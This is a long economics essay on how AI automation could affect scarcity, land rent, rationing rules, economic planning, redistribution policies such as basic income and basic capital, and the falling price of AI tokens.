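Education is partly a good of this kind. Free AI tutors could teach every student more mathematics, which is valuable in itself, but only a tenth of students can finish in the top tenth. If employers hire from that group, families will look for some other advantage once everyone has a tutor. Robots might build a castle for anyone who wants one, as Musk predicts, but owning a castle would then no longer bring status.

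Land differs from positional goods because its scarcity is physical and can sometimes be relieved, for example by building taller so that more people can live near a park. A race has only one first place, but people can hold more races, and many contests cost little to enter. Positional goods therefore need not take up a large part of spending in a rich society. They do when people compete for them with money, as they do for the best address in a city.

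Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds energy, minerals, human attention and trusted institutions to the things that may stay scarce once machines can do most thinking. Ruan also warns against reading a high price as a sign of high social value, since a monopolist can charge a lot for something that leaves people worse off.

### If machines do all the work

A more optimistic argument holds that all these costs will eventually disappear. A loaf of bread costs money because the farmer, the miller and the driver want to be paid. The bakery's oven costs money too, but only because other workers were paid to mine the ore and make the oven from steel. On this argument, every cost can be traced back to wages, so once machines do all the jobs, including making more machines, every cost and therefore every price should fall to zero.

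But some of the money along this chain pays for ownership rather than work. The farmer may rent a field, and the mining company may pay whoever owns the ore. Trammell estimates that owners of capital receive about half of the income across the whole supply chain for American computers and electronics. If wages in that chain disappeared and payments to owners stayed the same, costs would fall by about half. Prices are also relative. In the table above, a fall in the price of meals from 1 to 0.125 raises the price of land by half, so improving the robot kitchen can't make everything cheaper at once.

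Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) considers the extreme case in which AI can do every job given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. Even then, the price of computing power settles above zero, because there is always another useful way to use it. Suppose one unit can add $2 to the economy's output, and doing an accountant's work takes 50 units. Using AI for the accounts then means giving up $100 of other output. An accountant can still earn up to $100 for the work, because a client would use AI only if the accountant charged more than that.

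In the basic version of Restrepo's model, the cost of that work stays at $100 however much computing power there is. Total output keeps growing, so wages shrink towards zero as a share of income, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power. In a second version, AI also does research, and the equations imply that wages rise as technology improves, though their share of income still shrinks towards zero.

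The price of computing power holds up in the model partly because people always want more output. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that this excludes two familiar possibilities, that people have enough of some goods and that they care about their position relative to others. If people had enough of everything machines could make, one more unit of computing power would be worth very little. The optimists would then be right about those goods, but because demand had stopped growing, not because labour had disappeared from production.

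Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot lose from the change. They could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so the market has to pay them at least that much in total. This argument holds only if people and computing power are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would need farmland and electricity, and its members might have to outbid data centres for both. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson and colleagues are less confident and note that shortages of materials such as rare earth minerals could hold back growth however capable AI becomes.

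### Bottlenecks and growth

Nordhaus asks whether computing can replace other inputs or must work alongside them. He notes that people may love their phones but "cannot eat the electronic output". If information is a good substitute for labour and materials, cheaper computing makes growth accelerate. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Capital receives almost all the income by then, but wages also grow explosively because workers are still useful and hard to replace completely. If information is a poor substitute, further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering.

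Nordhaus devised six tests of which way the American economy was heading. Four were negative or ambiguous. The other two were positive, because capital's share of income and information technology's share of all capital were both rising, but at their past pace the takeoff was still a century or more away. The data end around 2015, before the current generation of AI, so they don't show whether machines have since become better substitutes for people. The energy needed for a calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers, which Nordhaus gives as a reason to doubt that physical limits will slow computing.

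Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the remaining obstacles weak links, like the one seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 while everything else worked. By their estimate, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks, and automation helps growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. But the tasks still left to people hold back the rest of production. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines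 have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

The main disagreement is over how soon that will happen. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which AI makes output 4 percent higher by 2040 and explosive growth becomes visible only after 2100. In their fastest scenario, the economy is growing 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation to arrive sooner and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent. Other economists question whether bottlenecks are decisive. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with one by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can still become explosive if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

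Several recent papers try to identify the last bottleneck:

- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies Baumol's argument to AI research itself, where the tasks that machines do worst come to set the pace.
- *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that once AI does the work, people who can check it become the scarce and expensive input.
- *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks to Restrepo's model. If an essential one remains that machines cannot do at any cost, human labour stays necessary even with unlimited computing power.

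In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), workers' income depends on a race between two effects of AI. AI takes away some of their tasks, which lowers their income, but it also makes them more productive at the tasks they keep.

Goods such as chairs can cost almost nothing even in a slow-growing economy that spends most of its effort on services such as haircuts. But whoever controls a bottleneck, such as a skill, a mineral or a power connection, can charge for it as long as the bottleneck lasts.

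### Ownership and access

The supply of land is fixed, so how much each person gets depends on what they own. In Song's model, once people have bought the automated good, the share of land each person gets is a weighted average of their share of land ownership and their share of everyone's remaining purchasing power before rent. With equal preference weights, each counts for half.

Suppose Ann owns all the land and Ben owns none. After they have bought their meals, 90 units of the general resource remain, 45 for each of them. Ann also receives the land rent of 90, including what she in effect pays herself for the land she uses, so she has 135 to spend. Both spend half of their money on land, which gives Ann three-quarters of it and Ben a quarter. The split is the same when meals cost more and only 60 units remain, as long as each still has half of them. Higher rent by itself doesn't reduce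 Ben's share, because the money he has left after meals rises by the same proportion as the rent.

If Ben loses his job to machines and his income falls from 45 of the 90 units to 5, his share of the land falls from a quarter to under 3 percent. He may still eat as well as Ann, since meals are cheap, but he can hardly afford a place to live. Allocating land by points instead of money could protect him, though it would not create more land.

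Making ownership of an asset more equal can make its use less equal. Suppose Ann owns 75 percent of the land and has 25 percent of the purchasing power, while Ben owns 25 percent of the land and has 75 percent of the purchasing power. Each uses half the land. If a reform then splits ownership equally, Ann's share of use falls to 37.5 percent and Ben's rises to 62.5 percent. Land reform reduces inequality in the more familiar case, where the people with the most land also have the most money.

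The same reasoning applies to computing power as long as it earns rent. Restrepo suggests that governments could tax the owners to pay everyone an income, or treat computing power as a public resource and share out its earnings. Imas prefers giving people shares in companies, because people who live on government cheques depend on whoever is in power. But someone has to choose the shares, and today's leading AI company could turn out to be worthless. A government could spread this risk by taxing consumption and buying shares in many companies for everyone, an option discussed in the interview with Patel.

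An equal distribution of wealth may not last, because people differ in how much they save. Trammell points out that someone who never tires of what capital can buy, such as a person who wants to explore the universe, will save more than someone who is content with a comfortable life. In the long run, those who save more own most of the wealth. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could also gain enough political power to change the rules that determine how everyone else gets paid.

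## What theory says about sharing things out without prices

If people got land with points instead of money, someone who lost their job to machines could keep a home, but somebody would have to decide how many points that person gets. Prices allocate goods according to what people want and what they can pay, and people usually want another rule because they don't want ability to pay to decide who gets what. Other rules allocate goods according to how long people will wait, for example, or what an official can find out about them, and each rule wastes something different.

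### Ten loads of firewood

Suppose twenty households in a cold valley have ten loads of firewood for the winter. Ten houses are draughty and ten are snug. Half of each group is well off and half is poor, so there are five households of each combination. If wood were free and unlimited, a draughty house would burn 1.7 loads and a snug one 1.3, which comes to 30 loads in total. When wood has a price, everyone burns less, and poor households cut back most because a dollar matters more to them:

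loads bought = loads burned if free − λ × (price / $100)

The weight λ measures how much a dollar matters to a household. It is 0.7 for the well off, 1.3 for the poor and 1 on average.

At $100 a load, the households together buy exactly ten loads. A well-off family in a snug house buys 0.6 of a load, while a poor family in a draughty house buys only 0.4. If everyone had the average λ of 1, each draughty house would buy 0.7 of a load at the same price and each snug house 0.3. The table uses this as the ideal division because only need affects it. The wood then provides comfort worth $1,290, counting the same comfort equally whoever enjoys it. A household's loss under another rule is $50 times the square of the difference, in loads, between its share and its ideal share.

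| Rule | Draughty, well off | Draughty, poor | Snug, well off | Snug, poor | Comfort lost | Other waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal division | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | $0 | – |
| Price of $100 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | $90 | None, since the seller receives the $1,000 |
| Queue | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | $0 | 50 hours, worth $1,000 |
| Lottery for whole loads | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | $290 | None |
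| Equal points | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $40 | None |

The queue works perfectly here because of the assumption that an hour in line is as much of a burden to everyone as losing $20 is to a household of average means. Each load takes five hours of waiting, so rich and poor bear the same burden to get one and differ only in need. But the waiting uses up $1,000 of the $1,290, and nobody receives it. And if well-off families pay others to stand in line for them, the wood goes to much the same people as it would if it were sold.

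Some rules deliberately make people waste effort. BITRE, an Australian government research bureau, describes national parks that close the roads to some campsites to keep out people who aren't dedicated enough to outdoor life. This selects for keen campers, but it also keeps out keen people who can't walk far.

A lottery needs only a list of names. It does badly with firewood because a second half-load is worth less than the first, so splitting the wood is better than giving whole loads to half the valley. Lotteries make more sense for things that can't be split. Suppose the ten units were stoves, and the ten well-off households bought them all. Five stoves would go to draughty houses, the same as the average under a lottery. But if eight of the ten draughty houses belonged to poor families, only two would get stoves through the market, while five on average would still get them through a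 lottery.

Equal points give the same result as equal rations if the points buy only firewood, since nobody has a reason to save any. Points work better when people can spend them on several things. Suppose each household gets 100 points to spend on wood and lamp oil. If draughty households spend 70 on wood and snug ones 30, a load costs 100 points and everyone gets the ideal amount. American food banks use a similar points system to share out donated food.

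The points must not be exchangeable for money, or the rich will buy them. The ban also rules out trades that would help both sides. Song calculates the loss from equal points when people differ in how much they want a single good. If Ann cares three times as much about it as Ben does, the best division gives her three-quarters, but equal points give her half. By Song's formula, the equal split reduces their combined satisfaction as much as losing about 12 percent of the good would. In Song's simulations, a market can do better or worse than points, depending on whether the people who own the most also have the most money.

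Officials could also inspect the houses and give each draughty one 0.7 of a load. Compared with equal rations, this adds $40 of comfort across the valley, so inspections are worthwhile only if they cost less than $2 a house. Families also have a reason to make their houses seem draughty, for example by leaving a window open during the inspection.

### When rationing serves need better than price

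The firewood example follows the model in Weitzman's *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity* (1977). Martin Weitzman, an American economist, wanted to settle an old argument. Supporters of markets say that prices direct scarce goods to the people who want them most, while their opponents say that prices direct them to the people with the most money. Weitzman thought both were partly right and derived a formula for which effect is larger:

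advantage of price over equal rations = variance due to need − variance due to income

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the valley, need moves a household's purchases 0.2 of a load above or below the average, and income moves them 0.3. The result is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, so equal rations serve need better. If incomes were more equal, with λ at 0.9 and 1.1, income would move purchases by only 0.1. The result would then be 0.04 − 0.01 = +0.03, so prices would serve need better. The four types of household would buy 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 loads, which would lose $10 of comfort, compared with $40 under equal rations.

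Nobody can observe λ, but Weitzman gives a version of the test that uses only purchases. Price does better than rationing if the variance of purchases among people with the same income is more than half the variance among everyone. In the valley, the two variances are 0.04 and 0.13. Since 0.04 is less than half of 0.13, rationing does better.

Weitzman notes in a footnote that income affects purchases through the price, so a higher price makes rationing more attractive and a lower price less so. If the valley had 25 loads instead of ten, the price would be $25. Income would then move each household only 0.075 of a load from its ideal share, and selling at that price would lose less than $6 of comfort, while equal rations would still lose $40. With 30 loads, the price would be zero and everyone would take what they wanted. Falling costs therefore strengthen the case for free access but weaken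 the case for replacing prices with equal rations.

The model leaves out where the money goes, which Weitzman warns "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". If the valley shares the $1,000 equally, each household gets $50, which matters more to a poor family than a slightly better division of firewood. The formula also assumes that need and income are unrelated. If poor people tend to live in draughty houses, rationing looks better than it does in the formula.

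### Rations that people can sell

One way to give the poor some of that money is to let people trade their rations. In the valley, a poor family in a snug house could sell its half-load for $50. If the extra income doesn't change what people buy, the wood goes to the same families as it would in a market, but the poor receive some of the proceeds. A family that sells its ration prefers the cash, but a government that wants every child to sleep in a warm room may not be satisfied.

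*Queues, Rations, and Market* (Sah 1987) compares ways to allocate a good that the government can buy at cost and in limited quantity. The poor do best with rations they can sell, then rations they can't sell, then queues, and worst under an ordinary market. The rich do best under the market if they own more of the good than they use, because they collect the profits from its high price.

Sah corrects the common belief that letting people trade rations can't hurt anyone. Suppose that five of twenty families are poor and want only 0.2 of a load each, even at the low official price. The government can then let the other fifteen have 0.6 each. Once people can sell their rations, all twenty will claim the maximum, and the limit falls to 0.5. A family that wanted exactly 0.6 now has to buy the last 0.1 of a load at the higher market price.

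Economists who work on redistributive market design look for the best combination of such rules when nobody can observe who is poor. They infer it from people's choices. A family that accepts a small free allowance when it could buy as much as it likes probably has little money to spare.

Much of this work, including papers by Piotr Dworczak, Scott Duke Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour, assumes that a planner controls the whole market. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) instead lets people leave the programme and buy from private sellers. Its best design generally combines a public option (a basic amount that the government provides), a subsidy that changes with the amount bought, and a private market for everyone else. For firewood, that might mean a free third of a load for people who want no more. Those who turn down the free wood would pay a reduced price if they wanted somewhat more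 than that, and the ordinary price otherwise.

### A commons run by its users

Neighbours already know which houses are draughty, while an inspector would have to visit each one to find out. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that use this kind of local knowledge to manage pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where for centuries a rule stopped people from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Anyone could check this by counting cows, without estimating what the grass was worth.

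Ostrom drew eight design principles from communities whose arrangements had lasted. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Anarchist Automation*, wants them to apply wherever people run part of an automated economy as a commons:

- A clear line separates members from outsiders.
- Members benefit in proportion to what they contribute.
- People affected by the rules can help to change them.
- Someone monitors both the resource and the members.
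- Penalties start small and grow with repeated violations.
- Members can settle disputes cheaply.
- Outside authorities recognise the group's right to organise.
- Large systems consist of smaller groups nested within bigger ones.

Under these principles, outsiders get nothing and members who contribute little may get less, so access is not free. The waste is mostly time spent in meetings and on patrol, along with any surplus that outsiders would have valued more. A commons also loses some of its advantage as it grows, because neighbours cannot judge twenty million houses the way they can judge twenty. Ostrom's answer was to nest groups inside larger ones, which helps villages share a river but gives them no obvious way to compare the value of its water with that of steel.

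### Kropotkin's rule and the cost threshold

Peter Kropotkin proposed in *The Conquest of Bread* (1892) that people should take freely whatever the community has in abundance and share out equally whatever runs short, with preference for children, the old and the sick. He pointed to town water supplies, where households already drew as much as they liked and would accept a ration in a drought. Israeli kibbutzim later tried something similar with a wider range of goods.

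Garrido-Merchán turns this into a rule about marginal cost. Let *c*(*g*) be the marginal cost of a good *g*, and let ε be a small threshold. Then

goods without a price = all goods with *c*(*g*) ≤ ε

People receive goods below the cost threshold according to need, as long as the combined ecological footprint of those goods stays within a budget *E*. Associations of producers and consumers trade goods above the threshold at prices based on cost or labour time, and nobody earns anything merely from owning land or machines. Kropotkin himself set no cost threshold. Garrido-Merchán notes that Kropotkin based his argument on the claim that all production is a joint achievement of society.

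The paper offers this as a research programme and leaves open who would set ε, how to ration goods when the ecological budget runs out, how to stop informal markets, how new goods would enter, and how well off people would be under the rule. The rule also depends on strong automation, because little will be free if machines can't push the cost of many goods below the threshold.

The firewood example suggests a way to choose ε. Suppose the valley can get as much wood as it likes at *c* dollars a load. If the wood is free, households burn some that is worth less to them than it costs. The total waste across the valley is 0.1*c*² dollars, which is $40 at a cost of $20 a load but only 40 cents at a cost of $2. If keeping accounts and collecting payment costs $20 a winter, free access is better once a load costs less than about $14. If households respond ten times as strongly to price, the cutoff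 falls to about $4.50. The threshold should therefore vary with how strongly people's use of a good responds to its price. For example, a town could be right to give away drinking water but charge for water used on golf courses, even if the drinking water costs much more to supply.

*Which allocation system is more effective in getting a commodity* (1996) extends Weitzman's model and finds that a well-chosen controlled price does better than free access. This supports charging a small price for a good while it is still scarce.

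The ecological budget creates a bigger problem. Suppose each request for computing costs a hundredth of a cent, well below any sensible threshold, but together the requests would use more electricity than the budget allows. Someone has to turn some requests away, so computing is scarce even though each unit costs almost nothing. The community must again choose among queues, points and prices. It also can't set a separate limit for each good without deciding how to divide the budget between uses such as computing and heating.

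Informal markets would appear wherever people could use a free good to make one that has a price. If bread were free and pork were not, a farmer could feed loaves to pigs and sell the meat. To prevent this, the community could limit loaves per person, which would end free access, or police what people do with their bread.

### Steel, land and computing time

The farmer's pigs are an example of a larger problem that economists argued over for decades in the socialist calculation debate. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He accepted that people under socialism could exchange consumer goods among themselves, but argued that if the state owned all the factories, land and raw materials, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices. Planners could then count tonnes and hours but couldn't tell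 whether a new railway was worth the steel and labour it would take away from other projects.

Suppose bread is free and a town is choosing between two designs for an automated bakery. One needs a tonne of steel and three hectares of land, and the other needs three tonnes of steel and one hectare. Both make the same bread with no workers. The second is better if a hectare of land is worth more in other uses than a tonne of steel. The town can't decide by counting the loaves people take, because that number would be the same either way. It needs a rate of exchange between steel and land, which depends on every other project in the economy that could use them. Free consumer goods make the problem slightly harder, because the bakery has no sales to show what its bread is worth.

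The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37) that prices don't require private ownership. A planning board could announce a price for steel, land and every other input. It would tell factory managers to use the cheapest combination of inputs and to expand output until the cost of one more unit equalled its price. The board would raise the price of steel when steel ran short and lower it when steel piled up. It would find the right prices by trial and error, much as a market does. Lange also accepted free distribution for goods that people would use hardly any more of if they were free. Salt is a plausible example.

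Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, thought Lange had assumed away the difficulty. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on consists of short-lived local facts, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine. People on the spot know these facts but often never write them down. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users cut back without needing to know why it is scarce. In earlier replies to Lange, Hayek had also doubted that a board could keep up with changing conditions or set sensible prices for machines built to order. Another weakness of Lange's scheme is that managers who neither gain from good investments nor lose from bad ones have little reason to look hard for the best method.

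Garrido-Merchán concedes much of this and keeps prices for scarce inputs. But prices based on labour time would work badly for land, which takes no labour to make. Two equal fields would cost the same, even if one lay next to a city and a hundred groups wanted it. The community could auction the use of the field near the city and share out the proceeds, as Hotelling wanted to do by taxing site values. The scarcity rent would then go to everyone instead of to a landlord, which seems to fit the paper's aims better than labour-time prices do.

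### Could AI do the planning?

In the 1960s, Lange suggested that a computer could now solve the equations that the board had been meant to solve by trial and error. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had already shown how such a calculation might work in 1939, when he developed a method for getting the most output from limited machines and materials. Along with a plan, the method gives each input a "shadow price", which is the extra output that one more unit would allow. A computer that chose the best bakery would find shadow prices for steel and land, so AI planning could take money out of the decision, but there would still be an exchange rate between inputs.

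Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have recently revived the case for central planning, arguing that AI makes it more feasible because it is better at gathering and processing data, as Levine (2026) reports in *July 2026*. Their argument directly challenges Hayek. Sensors can detect an idle machine, and an AI system can read a million repair notes that no planning board would have had time to open. Levine contrasts this with the view of Séb Krier, who expects AI agents to make bargaining and contracts so quick that more specialists can work as independent firms. Levine considers both effects real and notes that they lead to opposite predictions about firm size.

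Firms are a useful test because they already plan internally. Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task on the market. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that AI's effect on the economy depends both on how good agents are at their own tasks and on how well they work together. In a summary of the research, Imas writes that past a certain level AI could break the "Coasian ceiling on firm size". Planning would then spread through competition, as large firms absorbed tasks they used to buy from others.

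The internal planning of companies such as Walmart is good evidence for planning within a market but much weaker evidence for planning without one, though some socialists treat it as proof that planning works on a large scale. Walmart buys trucks and land at prices that other buyers help to set, and it learns from its profits whether its plan was any good. A single firm that ran the whole economy would have no such prices and could not use profits to judge its plan.

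Better data and faster computers also don't give people a reason to report their needs honestly. Suppose a planner shares out computing time by asking each laboratory's AI assistant how much the laboratory needs. If a laboratory gives up nothing by asking for more, it does best by telling its assistant to exaggerate. To prevent this, the planner has to either charge a price for computing time or have laboratories request it from a limited budget of points.

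In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues consider auctions as a way to divide resources fairly among AI agents. If everyone had the same budget, an auction would keep the information that prices carry and remove the advantage of wealth. People would still have to agree on the budgets, including whether a hospital should get more than a film studio.

AI may also make the economy harder to plan. If every household and firm uses agents that change their plans by the minute and invent new products, a planner has more to track. Garrido-Merchán accepts that machine learning can do part of the planning but wants it to support many separate groups, because a single owner of all the automated machinery would be too easy to capture. Even a perfect calculation would not settle who decides the plan's aims.

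### Free services, cash or shares

None of these rules gives Ben an income. If wages stop providing one, a government can supply goods directly, pay people cash, or give them part of the capital that produces the goods.

Song compares giving people free goods with giving them the cash those goods cost. Suppose a meal costs $2 and the government gives each person five a week, which they can't resell. A person who got $10 instead could buy the same five meals, or buy three and spend $4 on something else. Cash is therefore at least as good for the recipient, unless people choose badly or their choices affect others.

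The result changes if the aim is that everyone eats at least five meals. A person who now buys two meals and would spend 40 cents of each extra dollar on food would need another $15 in cash to reach five, but providing the five meals costs $10. Song proves that direct provision is the cheapest way to guarantee a minimum, though it leaves some people with more food than they would have chosen. Governments provide schools for much the same reason when they want every child to attend.

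Cash payments also leave people exposed to price changes. A payment of $1,000 a month covers rent of $500 and food of $300. If automation cuts the food bill to $50 but rent rises to $1,000, the same payment no longer covers both. A guaranteed home would protect the tenant, but the state would have to find the land. Free food would help little, because food would already be cheap. The case for free services may therefore be strongest for housing and care, which are the hardest to provide free, rather than for goods that machines make at almost no cost.

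Cash payments can push up the price of land. In Song's model, moving a dollar from a rich person to a poor one raises land rent only if the poor person would spend more of it on land than the rich person would. For example, rent rises if the poor person would spend 50 cents of the dollar on land and the rich person would have spent 20, and it falls if those figures are reversed.

The research organisation Epoch AI published a different way of comparing the options in June 2026. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, including full robotics, arrange them by how much control people get over capital:

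| Arrangement | What people receive | Their control over capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of machines | None |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Only through voting, taxes and regulation |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from capital that the state owns | Through the state as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares and dividends | Directly, as shareholders |
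| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines that their owners can redirect or shut down | Physical as well as legal |

Under universal basic services, the state provides food, housing and other necessities. This restricts how people use their income and does little to change who controls capital. A sovereign wealth fund can pay for services like these or for cash payments. Alaska's fund pays cash to residents, while Norway's supports public services.

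Control over capital matters because it could replace workers' power to strike. Trammell and Ho describe a common worry that democracy and the welfare state grew partly because elites needed workers, and that payments may not last once elites no longer need workers. Kill switches would let people turn off machines much as they once withheld their labour. Trammell and Ho concede that this might sound cartoonish, but they find it a helpful illustration of what control over capital means in the extreme case. As evidence against the worry, they point out that rich countries already make large transfers to old and disabled people whose work employers don't value highly, and nothing rules out these transfers continuing indefinitely.

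Trammell and Ho then ask why the state should hand out shares when people could buy them with their basic income. One reason is that people might save too little, or invest badly because they are used to relying on wages. Concentrated ownership might also endanger everyone, in which case each person who owns some capital helps protect others. And a large fund can make private investments and vote as a shareholder more cheaply than millions of small investors can. These are the usual arguments for giving people a particular good, such as food, instead of money, applied here to capital. They fail if the fund's managers or the government misuse those votes.

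Ownership can also affect how much firms automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which a firm that replaces its workers keeps the savings, but other firms lose the money those workers used to spend with them. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group. Basic income doesn't change this incentive. Giving workers shares corrects part of it, and a tax on automation can correct all of it. The same tax would mostly delay useful machines in an economy where the lost spending is small or where automation creates many new jobs.

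Jacobs and Imas (2026) review eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, published in July 2026 by the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. They judge the policies by their effects on people's agency and democratic power, their effects on welfare and resilience, how well they hold up in different economic scenarios, and their feasibility. These tests can conflict. For example, a government could start paying cash fairly quickly through existing tax and benefit offices, but a fund large enough to replace wages would give people a firmer claim and might take decades to build.

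Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* used an automated system of several AI agents to assess 24 policies. It recommends starting with a negative income tax, under which people with low earnings receive money from the tax office. With a guarantee of $10,000 and a reduction of 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $8,000 receives $6,000, and payments stop at earnings of $20,000. If nobody earns wages, everyone receives the full $10,000 and the policy becomes a basic income. A government could therefore adopt it without first predicting how far automation will go. But if wages disappeared, the money would have to come from taxes on capital, land or consumption.

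Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also leaves the choice open. As responses to unprecedented unemployment, the company lists basic income, sovereign wealth models and ways of sharing equity, but says it is less certain of the right answers than it is for milder scenarios. Companies that build AI have an interest in which policy governments choose, since a tax on automation would cost them more than a basic income paid from general taxes.

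## What records of costs and prices show

AI, solar power and 3D printing are the usual examples of technologies that could push marginal costs towards zero, and there is enough data on all three to check whether costs have fallen. AI, solar power and 3D printers have become much cheaper, but printed parts mostly have not.

### The price of a fixed level of AI ability

AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word, and quote prices per million tokens. These prices are hard to compare over time because the models keep improving, so Epoch AI tracks the price of a fixed level of ability. It takes the score that a well-known model achieved on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), finds cheaper models that later scored at least as high, and fits a trend line to the logarithms of their prices.

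GPT-4 scored 33 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small Microsoft model, Phi 4, scored 53 percent and cost 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the price of GPT-4's level of performance on these questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and a range of target scores, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, which end in February 2025, and Epoch AI was unsure they would continue.

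These rates are less precise than they look. The science trend is based on six models, and the price fell twelvefold in one week of 2024, when Anthropic released a cheap model. The target score was also low, since the questions are multiple choice and guessing would score 25 percent.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly, by 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It attributes the fall to competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms, and estimates that algorithms alone contribute about 3-fold a year.

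The best-known figure comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which found that the price of the cheapest model in GPT-4's class fell about a thousandfold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year. The paper used records from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models.

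### What buyers actually pay

The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid hardly changed during 2025. It stayed close to $1 per million tokens for input and between about $2 and $4 for output. Buyers moved to better models rather than paying less for the same ability. On the ability index that Demirer and colleagues use, the score of the model used for the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year. Sellers also tend to launch a new version at the old version's price, so a customer who always upgrades gets better answers for the same money.

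Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks list prices, reports that in November 2026 the cheapest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all cost 10 cents per million tokens of input and 50 cents per million of output. The most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic cost 80 times as much, at $8 for input and $40 for output. GPT-4 cost $30 for input in 2023, so the price of using the best model has fallen by less than three-quarters, while the price of using a model as capable as GPT-4 has fallen almost to zero.

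*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds a similar split. Prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, with almost no trend for flagships. But Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A flagship that becomes cheaper than that drops out of the group, so the definition helps keep the trend flat. The fits are also loose, with time explaining only 19 percent of the variation in prices for cheap models and 31 percent for mid-priced ones.

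The cost of a finished task depends on both the price per token and how much text the model generates while working, which varies between models. Willison cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list prices and earned the same score, but running the tests cost $5,324 with GPT-6 Astra and $13,129 with Claude Fable 5.1. Willison also asks each new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra is a fifth cheaper per token than the previous version, but at the highest effort setting its drawing cost 89 cents, up from 63. At the next setting down, the cost fell from 34 cents to 18.

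Competition seems to bring prices down where many firms can sell the same thing. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, because its trained parameters are free to download, and Demirer and colleagues found 14 such models with at least ten sellers each. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same measured ability, yet they accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter by the end of 2025. Either the measure of ability misses something buyers care about, or buyers distrust the cheaper models.

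### Whether cheaper tokens mean smaller bills

Whether people spend more or less on AI as it gets cheaper depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Total spending rises as the price falls if the elasticity is above one, and shrinks if it is below one. People in the AI industry often invoke the Jevons paradox, which requires an elasticity above one. It is named after the English economist who noticed in 1865 that coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient.

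Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of 1.11 by comparing sellers of the same open model from day to day. If that figure held for the whole market, halving the price would multiply use by 2.16 and raise spending by 8 percent, while a tenfold price cut would raise spending by 29 percent. But when one seller cuts its price, much of its new business comes from rivals and adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's own software also sends many requests to cheap sellers automatically. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be lower, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox probably doesn't apply in the short run. If the true figure were 0.7, a tenfold price cut would raise use fivefold and halve spending.

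Ramp, an American company that manages business expenses, reports in *The tokenmaxxing comedown* that its customers' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Price cuts can't explain most of that increase, because average prices on OpenRouter were steady over the same period. Better models gave firms new reasons to buy. An elasticity measured over days can't capture this effect, because it holds the product and its uses fixed.

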